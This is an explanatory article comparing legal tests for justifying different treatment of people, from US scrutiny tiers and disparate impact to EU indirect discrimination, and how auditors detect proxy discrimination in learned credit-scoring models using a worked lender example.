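# Requiring AI systems to justify the distinctions they draw between people

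## Legal tests for treating people differently, and how models sort people

When a lender approves one loan applicant and refuses another, the refused applicant may want to know what justifies the difference. Telling them that their score was too low does not justify it, because the score only shows where they fell relative to the lender's cutoff. The lender would have to explain the purpose of the cutoff and show how well it serves that purpose. It might also have to show why a cutoff that hurt fewer people would not have worked as well.

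For more than a century, courts have built tests for when a legislature, an employer or a business may treat people differently, and these tests make up much of equality law. They developed around rules that people wrote. Many lenders, employers and public agencies now sort people with learned models, programs whose sorting rules come from a statistical fit to past cases. Lawyers, regulators and the auditors who examine these models have to work out how far the existing tests can govern them.

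Most legal systems restrict different treatment based on certain traits, called protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. Treating a person worse because of such a trait is disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, is harder to spot. It occurs when a rule does not mention the trait but disadvantages the people who have it, and whoever is responsible for the rule cannot sufficiently justify it.

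### Every law draws lines

A pension age separates people above it from people below it, and a licensing law separates opticians from everyone else. A constitution that forbade every law imposing any inequality would forbid legislation itself. The encyclopedia entry *Equal Protection of the Laws* credits this point to Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, whose 1949 article, *The Equal Protection of the Laws*, gave American lawyers much of the vocabulary they still use to judge classifications.

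Tussman and tenBroek interpreted the old principle that the law should treat similar people alike to mean people who are similar with respect to the law's purpose. Their test compares the people who have the trait the law names with the people its purpose would reach. The classification fits perfectly if the two groups are identical and is worthless if they have no members in common. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses people its purpose would reach, and over-inclusive when it burdens people its purpose does not require it to burden.

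Many rules are both overinclusive and underinclusive. Tussman and tenBroek's example was the wartime treatment of American citizens of Japanese ancestry, which the government defended as a precaution against sabotage. The measure burdened many loyal people, and it left alone citizens of German or Italian ancestry, whose loyalty the same reasoning would have put in doubt.

Based on this analysis and the case law, most legal tests include a distinction between people, an aim, a fit between the two, and a rule about who must prove what. Some also require a comparison with alternatives. Legal systems differ mainly in how much they demand of each part.

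### Tiers of scrutiny in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. How closely a court examines a classification depends on the trait it uses, and *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) summarizes the Supreme Court's levels, or tiers, of scrutiny. Under rational-basis review, which applies to ordinary laws, judges presume that a law is valid and uphold it if the classification is rationally related to a legitimate state interest. Laws that classify by race, national origin or alienage (foreign citizenship) face strict scrutiny, under which the state needs a compelling interest and a law tailored to it. Laws that classify by sex face intermediate scrutiny and are upheld only if the classification is substantially related to an important interest. The Court based this ranking on how relevant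 each trait tends to be to legitimate state interests. Race is so seldom relevant that a law relying on it probably reflects prejudice, and legislatures are unlikely to correct such a law soon.

The case concerned a supervised home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities in Cleburne, Texas. The city required a special permit under a zoning rule about hospitals for the "feeble-minded", and the council refused it by three votes to one. The Court applied only rational-basis review, because intellectual disability often does affect what people need from the state. It still ruled against the city, by testing each of the city's reasons against the uses that the zoning rule allowed on the same site without a permit, including boarding houses, fraternity houses, hospitals and nursing homes.

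The city worried about crowding and about the house standing on a flood plain, but a nursing home could have opened there without a permit, and a fraternity could have housed as many people. It feared that pupils at the junior high school across the street would harass the residents, yet about 30 pupils with intellectual disabilities already attended that school. The neighbours were hostile, but the Court held that a city may not give effect to private bias. After these comparisons ruled out the city's other reasons, the Court concluded that the permit requirement rested on "an irrational prejudice".

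Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the city should lose in *Cleburne* but objected that the Court had not applied ordinary rational-basis review. Under the ordinary test, a legislature may address a problem one step at a time, leaving similar cases alone, and it needs no evidence to justify where it draws the line. Courts may even uphold a law based on a purpose the lawmakers never had in mind. Marshall thought the ordinance would surely have passed that test. He was right that "rational basis" covers two very different tests, so anyone who proposes to hold a model to it has to choose between a check that almost everything passes and the searching comparison the justices made in *Cleburne*.

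Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the majority, doubted that the tiers described what judges do. He asked the same questions in every case. Which class does the law harm, and has the law disfavoured that class before? What public purpose does the law serve? What characteristic of the class justifies treating it differently?

These constitutional tests bind governments, not private lenders. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a challenger who relies on the Constitution must prove that the government acted with a discriminatory purpose, and unequal results alone are not enough.

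### Reasonable classification in India and Singapore

Indian courts read the constitutional guarantee of equality as permitting reasonable classification on two conditions. The law must rest on an "intelligible differentia", a feature that distinguishes the people inside the class from those outside it. That feature must also have a rational relation to the object of the law. Courts in Malaysia, and then in Singapore, added a preliminary question of whether the law differentiates between people at all.

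Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the test in 1998 to a corruption statute that let prosecutors charge citizens, but not foreigners, for corrupt acts committed abroad. Citizenship is an easily recognised feature. The court upheld the law because it found that the distinction was linked to the statute's object, which it took to be tackling corruption abroad that affects Singapore. It accepted that leaving foreigners out respected the sovereignty of other states.

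The test is lenient. Judges strongly presume that the law is valid, tolerate considerable over- and under-inclusion, and do not ask whether a narrower law would have worked. A classification can also pass when the law's purpose is itself objectionable, which is one reason Indian judges now also ask whether a law is arbitrary. The test does, however, require an intelligible feature, which the American tiers do not separately require. Statutes meet this requirement almost automatically because their text states the feature.

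### Disparate impact and indirect discrimination

Disparate-impact law applies to private employers regardless of their intent. It dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. It dropped that policy in 1965, when Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. But it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor, and both a diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for new hires in the better-paid departments.

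Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case the Court cited, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

The appeal court had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the Supreme Court left that finding alone. The company lost because it had never seriously studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted how well anyone did the work. A vice president testified only that the requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas, hired under the earlier rules, continued to do those jobs satisfactorily and win promotion. "The touchstone is business necessity," the Court wrote, and it required any test to measure a person's fitness for the particular job, not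 their general abilities.

The next fight was over who had to prove the necessity. In the Supreme Court's *Wards Cove* decision of 1989 the majority required the employer only to produce evidence of a business justification, and left the workers to persuade the court that it was unsound. Congress undid this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The amended text, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission publishes as *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, sets out a sequence of three steps:

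1. The complaining party demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. To "demonstrate" means to produce the evidence and also to persuade the court.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by demonstrating an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

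In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described what lawyers now call a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA, as an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs. Title VII covers only employment, so lending in the United States falls under separate statutes on credit and housing.

The future of disparate-impact doctrine is uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the doctrine is unconstitutional as courts now interpret it. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute that view in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The Supreme Court is about to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

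European law applies a proportionality test to similar cases. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. British law shortens this to "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In an early case, *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store gave part-time staff, most of them women, an occupational pension only if they had worked full time for 15 years out of 20. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The European Court of Justice held that such a policy was lawful if it met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it, and left the German courts to decide whether the store's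 policy did.

Because European law uses the word "necessary", an employer must explain why no milder measure would have worked once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. In the United States, the worker has to propose the better practice.

| Test | Distinction it applies to | Aim | Fit | Alternatives | Who must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rational basis | Most lines that governments draw | Any legitimate interest | Rational relation | No role | Challenger |
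| US intermediate scrutiny | Sex | Important interest | Substantial relation | Bear on fit | Government |
| US strict scrutiny | Race, national origin, most alienage rules | Compelling interest | Narrow tailoring | Government must consider neutral ones | Government |
| India and Singapore | Any class that a law marks off | The law's own object | Rational relation | No role | Challenger |
| US disparate impact | Neutral employment practice with unequal results | Business necessity | Job-relatedness | Worker may offer one | Worker, then employer, then worker |
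| EU and UK indirect discrimination | Neutral rule that disadvantages a group | Legitimate aim | Appropriate means | Employer must show that milder means would not do | Claimant, then employer |

### How a learned model sorts people

A credit model is trained on records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income, debts, length of credit history and missed payments, and the outcome the lender wants to predict, such as default within two years. This outcome is called the target. Training adjusts a mathematical function *f* until its estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as the method allows. For a new applicant with inputs *x*, the model produces a score *s* = *f*(*x*), here an estimated probability of default. The lender picks a threshold *t* and approves everyone whose score is no higher than *t*.

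The threshold usually depends on financial gains and losses. A lender that gains *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default can expect to profit when the probability of default, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*). If it gains $1 on a good loan for every $9 it loses on a bad one, the threshold is 10%. It therefore refuses an applicant with a 30% risk of default, although seven out of ten such applicants would repay. Some of this over-inclusion follows from the lender's gains and losses, and better prediction removes it only where the inputs distinguish the seven who would repay from the three who would not.

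People choose the inputs, the target, the records and the threshold, but nobody chooses the categories. Many credit models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which splits applicants on a few inputs, so a short job history may raise one applicant's score and hardly affect that of another with more savings. Some inputs may also be proxies, which carry information about race or sex even though the lender has left both out. The lender refuses everyone for whom *f*(*x*) is greater than *t*. It can list these people, but no short description covers them the way "has no diploma" covered the workers Duke Power kept out.

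An Indian or Singaporean court would have to decide whether "scored above 10%" is an intelligible distinguishing feature. It identifies people consistently, but an applicant or a judge cannot learn from it what those people have in common that matters to the loan.

### A lender with 2,000 applicants

A numerical example helps illustrate the legal terms. A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 each from groups A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic. Its current model, M0, approves 600 applicants from A and 400 from B. Of the 1,000 people it approves, 50 default. Of the 1,000 it refuses, we assume 450 would have repaid. M0 is the baseline for comparing any alternative model.

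| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by M0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Refused by M0 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |

If the lender's aim is to avoid defaults, Tussman and tenBroek's two classes are the 1,000 people M0 refuses and the 600 who would default, and 550 people belong to both. M0 is over-inclusive because it refuses 450 people who would have repaid, 45% of all those it refuses. It is under-inclusive because it approves 50 of the 600 who would default, about 8%. Its decisions fit the lender's aim for 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants.

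No real lender could fill in the whole table. Its own records would show the 50 defaults, but nobody can observe which of the refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received loans. The 450 here is an assumption.

The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 60% for A and 40% for B. M0 applies the same function and threshold to everyone, and the lender may have no record of who belongs to which group. An applicant from B could still point to the gap of 20 percentage points and ask the lender to justify it. The totals do not show how many of the 450 belong to B, or whether another model would have approved more of them without adding to the 50 defaults.

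## Finding the distinctions a model draws

The hypothetical lender's model, M0, has no stated rule that a court could examine, so an auditor first has to find out from the model's inputs, code and decisions whether it sorts people by race, sex or another protected characteristic.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

Several harmless inputs can jointly reveal a person's race or sex, so the information can remain in a lender's data even if its model has no field for either. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), most scholars of US law have assumed that leaving these fields out is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless somebody chose the other inputs in order to hurt a group.

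Suppose the lender holds 21 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they rent their home, and each fact is true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A. Someone who guesses an applicant's group from one fact, B for yes and A for no, will be right 60% of the time. If the facts vary independently within each group, someone who goes by the majority of all 21 will be right about 83% of the time, and with 101 facts about 98%. Real facts overlap (people who rent also tend to move more often), so accuracy rises more slowly than this as facts are added. Training can combine the facts in the same way without anyone intending it.

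Deleting a characteristic such as race from a model's data can leave other variables that reveal it, a problem computer scientists call redundant encoding. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) brought the problem to the attention of American discrimination lawyers. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already described a case to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A company called Evolv sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would quit, and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped the variable because segregated housing can tie distance to race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly an input must correlate with a protected group before an employer should worry, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

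Dropping one variable also achieves less than it seems to. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) uses Federal Reserve Bank of Boston mortgage applications and simulated defaults to train a model for a hypothetical lender, which prices loans by predicted risk. It concludes that lenders cannot make a model non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs, and that leaving out race can even widen the gap between groups. This can happen when an input means different things in different groups. If a short credit history is a sign of risk in group A but mostly reflects past refusals by banks in group B, a model with no group field applies the same average penalty to both and overcharges creditworthy people in B. Discarding group data also makes bias harder to detect, as Pauline Kim points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms*.

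How much the remaining inputs reveal varies from one dataset to another. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* examined the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. Machine learning applied to names and addresses guessed patients' race and ethnicity better than the standard statistical method did, mostly because it was better at identifying minority patients. The rest of the health record added little. A lender's data on shopping or web browsing may or may not reveal more than a hospital's records, so an auditor has to measure redundant encoding in each dataset.

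### What makes an input a proxy

Suppose M0's inputs include a postcode, and the lender's city has only two, North and South. Of the 1,000 applicants from group A, 800 live in North, while 800 of the 1,000 from group B live in South. M0 gives South residents a higher risk score. Whether that is proxy discrimination depends on the definition, and lawyers and computer scientists have defined the term differently.

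Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why an input is useful to a firm. They define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to a protected characteristic. Financial firms did this deliberately through redlining, when they refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. A firm can also do it unwittingly when the protected characteristic predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know but cannot measure more directly.

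An auditor can check this by controlling for the characteristic, which means testing whether the input still predicts the outcome among people in the same group. The table shows two hypothetical patterns of default among the lender's 2,000 applicants.

| Share who would default | If default depends on group | If default depends on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, North (800 people) | 20% | 24% |
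| Group A, South (200) | 20% | 36% |
| Group B, North (200) | 40% | 24% |
| Group B, South (800) | 40% | 36% |
| Everyone in North | 24% | 24% |
| Everyone in South | 36% | 36% |

A lender that never recorded the groups would see only the last two rows, which are identical in both patterns. When default depends on group, postcode makes no difference within either group. It predicts default only because it correlates with membership of B, so penalising applicants for it is proxy discrimination. When default depends on postcode, perhaps because a large employer in South has closed, postcode predicts default just as well within each group. The penalty still falls mostly on B, but Prince and Schwarcz would class it as ordinary disparate impact.

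A variable can be a proxy for one characteristic but not for another that it correlates with. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns to make genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers, more available to African Americans. If the insurer controlled for genetic risk, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. If it controlled for race, membership would probably predict claims as well as before, so membership is not a proxy for race, although many of the people who pay more are Black.

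On this definition, banning postcodes does not solve the problem. If members of B default more often because they have smaller savings, and the lender has no data on savings, the model will learn to use some other input that correlates with membership in B, possibly one that nobody would think to ban. If the lender collects data on savings, the postcode may stop being useful.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, leave aside the reason why an input is useful and examine the program itself. They split it into an intermediate calculation and the rest of the program, which takes the result of that calculation as an input. The program uses a proxy if the intermediate calculation is both strongly associated with the protected characteristic and influential on the output. They measure the two properties as follows:

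- **Association** between the calculation's result *X* and the characteristic *Z* is 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*,*Z*). Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known. Association is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other.
- **Influence** is the chance that the output for a randomly drawn person changes when the auditor replaces their *X* with that of another randomly drawn person.

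The auditor sets minimums for association and influence and looks for calculations that exceed both. For the lender's postcode, association is about 0.16, although someone who guesses an applicant's group from the postcode will be right 80% of the time. Suppose that switching the postcode would change M0's decision on 200 of the 2,000 applicants. Replacing a postcode at random switches it half the time, so influence is 5%. M0 then counts as using a proxy only if the auditor set the minimums below 0.16 and 5%, and the definition does not say where to set them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more about it. For now, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes, model developers increasingly decide which features are too closely linked to race.

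Datta and colleagues' measures are the same for both patterns in the table because they do not depend on why the postcode predicts default. The method leaves that question to a human judge, who reviews each use of a proxy and decides whether it is acceptable, for example because of business necessity. This seems sensible, since an auditor can often measure association and influence but may lack the data to establish the cause. However, that question is also the hardest legal one, and the judge would probably want the within-group comparison that Prince and Schwarcz propose.

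### Testing a model for proxies

Auditors can start by trying to predict the protected characteristic. They take applicants whose group they know, train a second model to guess the group from M0's inputs, and measure how often it is right about applicants left out of the training. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the lender's, so that the check can pick up the same kinds of input combinations. If the lender has no group records, the auditor has to estimate each applicant's group, usually from surnames and addresses, and any errors carry over into the result.

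A variable can be a weak proxy on average even when some of its categories are very close proxies. In a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, Weerts and colleagues measured how much each variable revealed about a person's sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's relationship to the householder scored highest, at only 0.271. But of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands, all but one were men, and of the 2,331 recorded as wives, all but three were women. The score was low because other categories, such as "not in family", contained many people of both sexes. Auditors therefore need to check each category as well as the average, and to be careful with small ones. For example, all the people from Laos were Asian or Pacific Islanders, but there were only 23 of them, too few to establish much.

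Accurate guesses show that the inputs could serve as a proxy, which Weerts and colleagues call proxy capacity, but not that the model uses them as one. A program could probably predict skin colour from face photographs, but that does not mean every system trained on those photographs treats people worse because of their skin colour.

Guessing the group from the model's decisions, instead of its inputs, comes closer to testing whether the model uses group information. M0 approves 600 people from A and refuses 600 from B, so someone who guesses A for every approval and B for every refusal will be right about 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants, or 60%. That figure follows directly from the gap in selection rates, which any accurate model will show if the groups default at different rates. The test can also miss a model that does use group information. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours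 white postcodes but hides it by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Race and offers are then unrelated, although the bank is still sorting people by a stand-in for race.

To find out whether M0 uses the postcode, the auditor can change only the postcode on each application and run the model again. This requires only the ability to submit applications and read the scores. The test shows which applicants' decisions would change, 200 in this case, and a rejected applicant could use the result as evidence. But changing one input at a time can miss effects that occur through other inputs. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a great deal to years of programming experience. Changing only the subject barely moves the score. But computer science students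 tend to start programming earlier, so a change of subject that also changed the years of experience could move it a lot.

The auditor could instead retrain the model without the postcode. If accuracy and the gap between groups hardly change, either the postcode did not matter or other inputs have taken its place. Repeating the prediction check on the remaining inputs helps distinguish these cases. Neither approach works well for inputs such as photographs, where no single field holds the suspected proxy. An auditor who wants to change only skin colour needs pairs of pictures that are otherwise identical, and writing style is even harder to vary on its own.

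An auditor with access to the code can use Datta and colleagues' algorithm, which measures the association and influence of each part of a program and returns the parts above both minimums. It would catch the bank that hides its use of postcodes. It can miss a proxy made up of many separate, weak calculations, which is a serious gap given how redundant encoding works. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on what a program computes can meet four natural requirements at once, so they based theirs on the program's text. Two programs that make identical decisions about everyone could therefore get different results, which is awkward for a legal test because applicants experience only the decisions.

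In the last technique, the developer includes the protected characteristic, here race, when training the model, so that the postcode does not pick up race's own effect. The developer then gives every applicant the same value for race when the model makes decisions. Gillis (2024) found in *Orthogonalizing Inputs* that the results are unstable. When many inputs are correlated, training may pick out different ones each time, and the resulting models produce meaningfully different gaps between groups once everyone has the same value for race. The within-group comparison in the two-postcode example is easy because there is only one input. In a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, there may be no reliable way to separate race's contribution to the prediction from the postcode's.

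Gillis concludes from these failures that regulators should stop scrutinising inputs and test the outcomes of lenders' models. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* instead proposes a statistical test for each input, arguing that approaches concerned only with predictive accuracy conflict with long-standing US law. Gillis is more convincing on redundant encoding, since a list of approved inputs guarantees little about their combinations. But outcome tests alone cannot settle a claim of direct discrimination in Europe, because that claim depends on why someone was treated worse.

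### Changing a person's race or sex on paper

Courts often ask what would have happened to the same person without the protected characteristic. Running this test on M0 reveals little, because the model has no field for group. Changing the group therefore changes nothing, and every model that leaves out the characteristic will pass.

The test is informative only if the auditor also changes the things that go with the group. Suppose M0 refuses an applicant from B who lives in South because their predicted default risk is 12%, above the 10% threshold. Changing only the group leaves the risk at 12%. Moving the applicant to North as well lowers it to 9%, and the model approves them. If the auditor also gives them the income and schooling they might have had as a member of A, the risk might fall to 6%. A model is counterfactually fair if it would give a person the same score had they belonged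 to the other group. To apply that definition, the auditor has to draw a diagram of what causes what, which determines whether to use the 12%, 9% or 6% figure.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to drawing an arrow from "sex" to "choice of university department" in a causal diagram, because this treats the choice as something separate that sex causes. They compare sex to religion, where a Catholic's beliefs and practices are part of being Catholic rather than effects of it. Similarly, they argue, the social patterns that link men to mathematics departments are part of what it means to be a man in our society. If an auditor removes those patterns to isolate the effect of sex, it is unclear what is left to change. Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument about race in 2018. Critics have also raised the practical problem that nobody can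 change a person's race and watch what happens, so no observation can confirm the auditor's result.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest a different kind of diagram, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes as a model of what makes up a category. It would show which practices and beliefs constitute a group's social position, so that people could argue about which uses of them are discriminatory. This may clarify a dispute, but it does not give an auditor a numerical measure.

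Defenders of the counterfactual test reply that it forces auditors to state exactly what they think caused the worse treatment, whether that is a narrow measure of race or a whole social structure. Courts also use such comparisons routinely. *Counterfactual fairness* examines a case about a food-delivery platform's ranking of its riders, in which the judge relied on a decree under which direct discrimination covers hypothetical comparisons as well as actual ones. The platform also made hypothetical comparisons, simulating a rider's score instead of deducting points when the rider had an accident at work or the platform malfunctioned. The court found that ignoring other reasons for absence was a deliberate design choice, not a technical limitation.

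The objection still has force, because an accident is a single event that a simulation can remove, and being a woman is not. A narrower test avoids much of the difficulty. An auditor can delete the word "women's" from a CV, as in "women's chess club", and see whether the score rises. If it does, the auditor has useful evidence that the model penalises that word, without having to imagine the same applicant as a man. The test gives little evidence about how the model treats the many other signs of an applicant's sex in a CV.

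### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

In Europe and Britain, how closely a proxy tracks a protected trait can decide a case, because a firm can justify indirect discrimination but rarely direct discrimination. In employment, the exception is a genuine occupational requirement, which *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) describes as a high bar. Accuracy does not justify direct discrimination either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

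Most legal writing about algorithms has dealt with indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that this focus is legally mistaken and that some common forms of algorithmic bias could be direct discrimination. European law does not require intent, so a lender cannot avoid liability by showing that it didn't know what its model was doing. A decision can be directly discriminatory because a protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not, or because the criterion used is inextricably linked to the characteristic. Weerts and colleagues focus on linked criteria because judges have not developed a test of human thinking that would transfer to a machine.

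The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people who had reached the state pension age swim for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old woman got in free and a 61-year-old man had to pay. The policy did not mention sex, but it could disadvantage only men, which made it direct discrimination. British courts now look for this "exact correspondence", which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone with that characteristic, since men over 65 also swam for free.

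The European Court of Justice is less strict and less predictable. It treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex in *Dekker* (1990). In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require such signs, even though the ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court refused to presume that country of birth reveals ethnic origin. The common question, according to Weerts and colleagues, is whether the claimant would have met the criterion but for the characteristic. They conclude that direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between the criterion and the characteristic, while a statistical association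 supports only a claim of indirect discrimination. This is an interpretation, because the courts have not spelled it out.

The link alone is not enough. The criterion must also have significantly influenced the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex. She lost because the tribunal found that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship. For a model, changing one input helps to show whether a criterion influenced the outcome. If the change turned an approval into a refusal, that would be good evidence that it did.

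A learned model can build an exact proxy by combining inputs that are harmless on their own. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone reveals little about an applicant's sex, and neither does being over 50, but everyone with both traits may be a man. Phone location data can also be an exact proxy, since some advertising technology is precise enough to tell the men's toilets from the women's. It is unclear how complicated a combination courts would accept as inextricably linked. An auditor who searches for exact proxies will also find some by chance. If 10,000 of a model's segments contained ten applicants each, and the segments had nothing to do with group, about ten of them would still consist entirely of people from B. An auditor should therefore check any such segment on new applicants and be able to explain why only people from B fall into it.

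Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a reason for doing so. Under this definition, a lender that did not know its model contained an exact proxy for sex would seem not to have directly discriminated, yet this is one of the cases that Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth want the law to cover.

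M0's postcode is not an exact proxy under the British test, because the penalty also hurts the 200 applicants from A who live in South. A European court might ask whether an applicant would still live in South if they did not belong to B, but *Jyske Finans* suggests that it would not presume a connection from the address alone. A challenge to the postcode would therefore probably proceed as indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

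## When a difference in outcomes must be justified

An applicant from group B who claims indirect discrimination must first show that the gap is large enough to matter and connect it to something the lender does. The lender has to justify its model only after that. For American employment cases, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a challenger must prove: a significant disparate impact on a protected group, a specific practice or selection criterion, and a causal relationship between the two. A challenger who cannot prove all of this loses, even if the lender's reasons are weak.

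### How large the gap must be

In 1978, the US agencies that enforce employment law adopted the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. M0 approves 40% of B and 60% of A, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. To reach it, M0 would have to approve 80 more people from B, raising that group's rate to 48%.

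Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, the best estimate of that chance would be the overall rate, 50%. The gap between two groups of 1,000 would then have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.022. The observed gap of 0.20 is about 8.9 standard deviations, a figure statisticians call *z*. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a suspect explanation.

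The two tests can disagree, as these hypothetical cases show:

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | *z* | Four-fifths guideline | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.9 | Gap | No gap |
| 1,000 | 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 8.9 | Gap | Gap |
| 10,000 | 60% and 58% | 0.97 | 2.9 | No gap | Gap |

With ten applicants in each group, six approvals against four means very little, because a lender that picked ten of the 20 at random would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. With 10,000 in each group, a gap of two percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Software that screens millions of people will almost always produce a statistically significant gap, so the size of the gap is the more useful measure for large systems.

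A weakness of the ratio is that it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 96% of group A and 92% of group B, the ratio of approvals is about 0.96, but B's refusal rate is twice A's. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that courts generally want a gap to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. It also reports that machine-learning researchers have relied too heavily on the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC called "merely a rule of thumb".

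European courts have no fixed threshold for how large a difference must be before it needs justification. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), women challenged a British rule that gave protection against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice thought those figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years.

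In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to qualify for promotion. The pass rate of minority candidates was about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why a rule disadvantages their group if they can show that it does. This helps people who challenge learned models, since they can rarely say which combination of inputs produced a gap in outcomes.

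### Whom to compare, and at which stage

The choice of denominator for a selection rate can decide a case. The usual choice is everyone who applied, but some people may not apply because they know they would fail. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court let a woman use national figures to challenge Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The figures showed that the two limits together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same day, the Court held that the district's teaching staff should be compared with qualified teachers in the area, because teaching requires qualifications that most people lack. The Montgomery County school admissions case, which the Supreme Court is about to review, also involves a dispute over the right comparison.

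A lender may argue that the two groups differ in income or debts and that only similar applicants should be compared. Investigators can make that comparison with regression, a statistical method that estimates the gap while holding other factors constant. New York's financial regulator used it after customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse credit terms. Chien and colleagues recount that the regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, and that the bank could point to factors such as credit scores and missed payments in each complaint.

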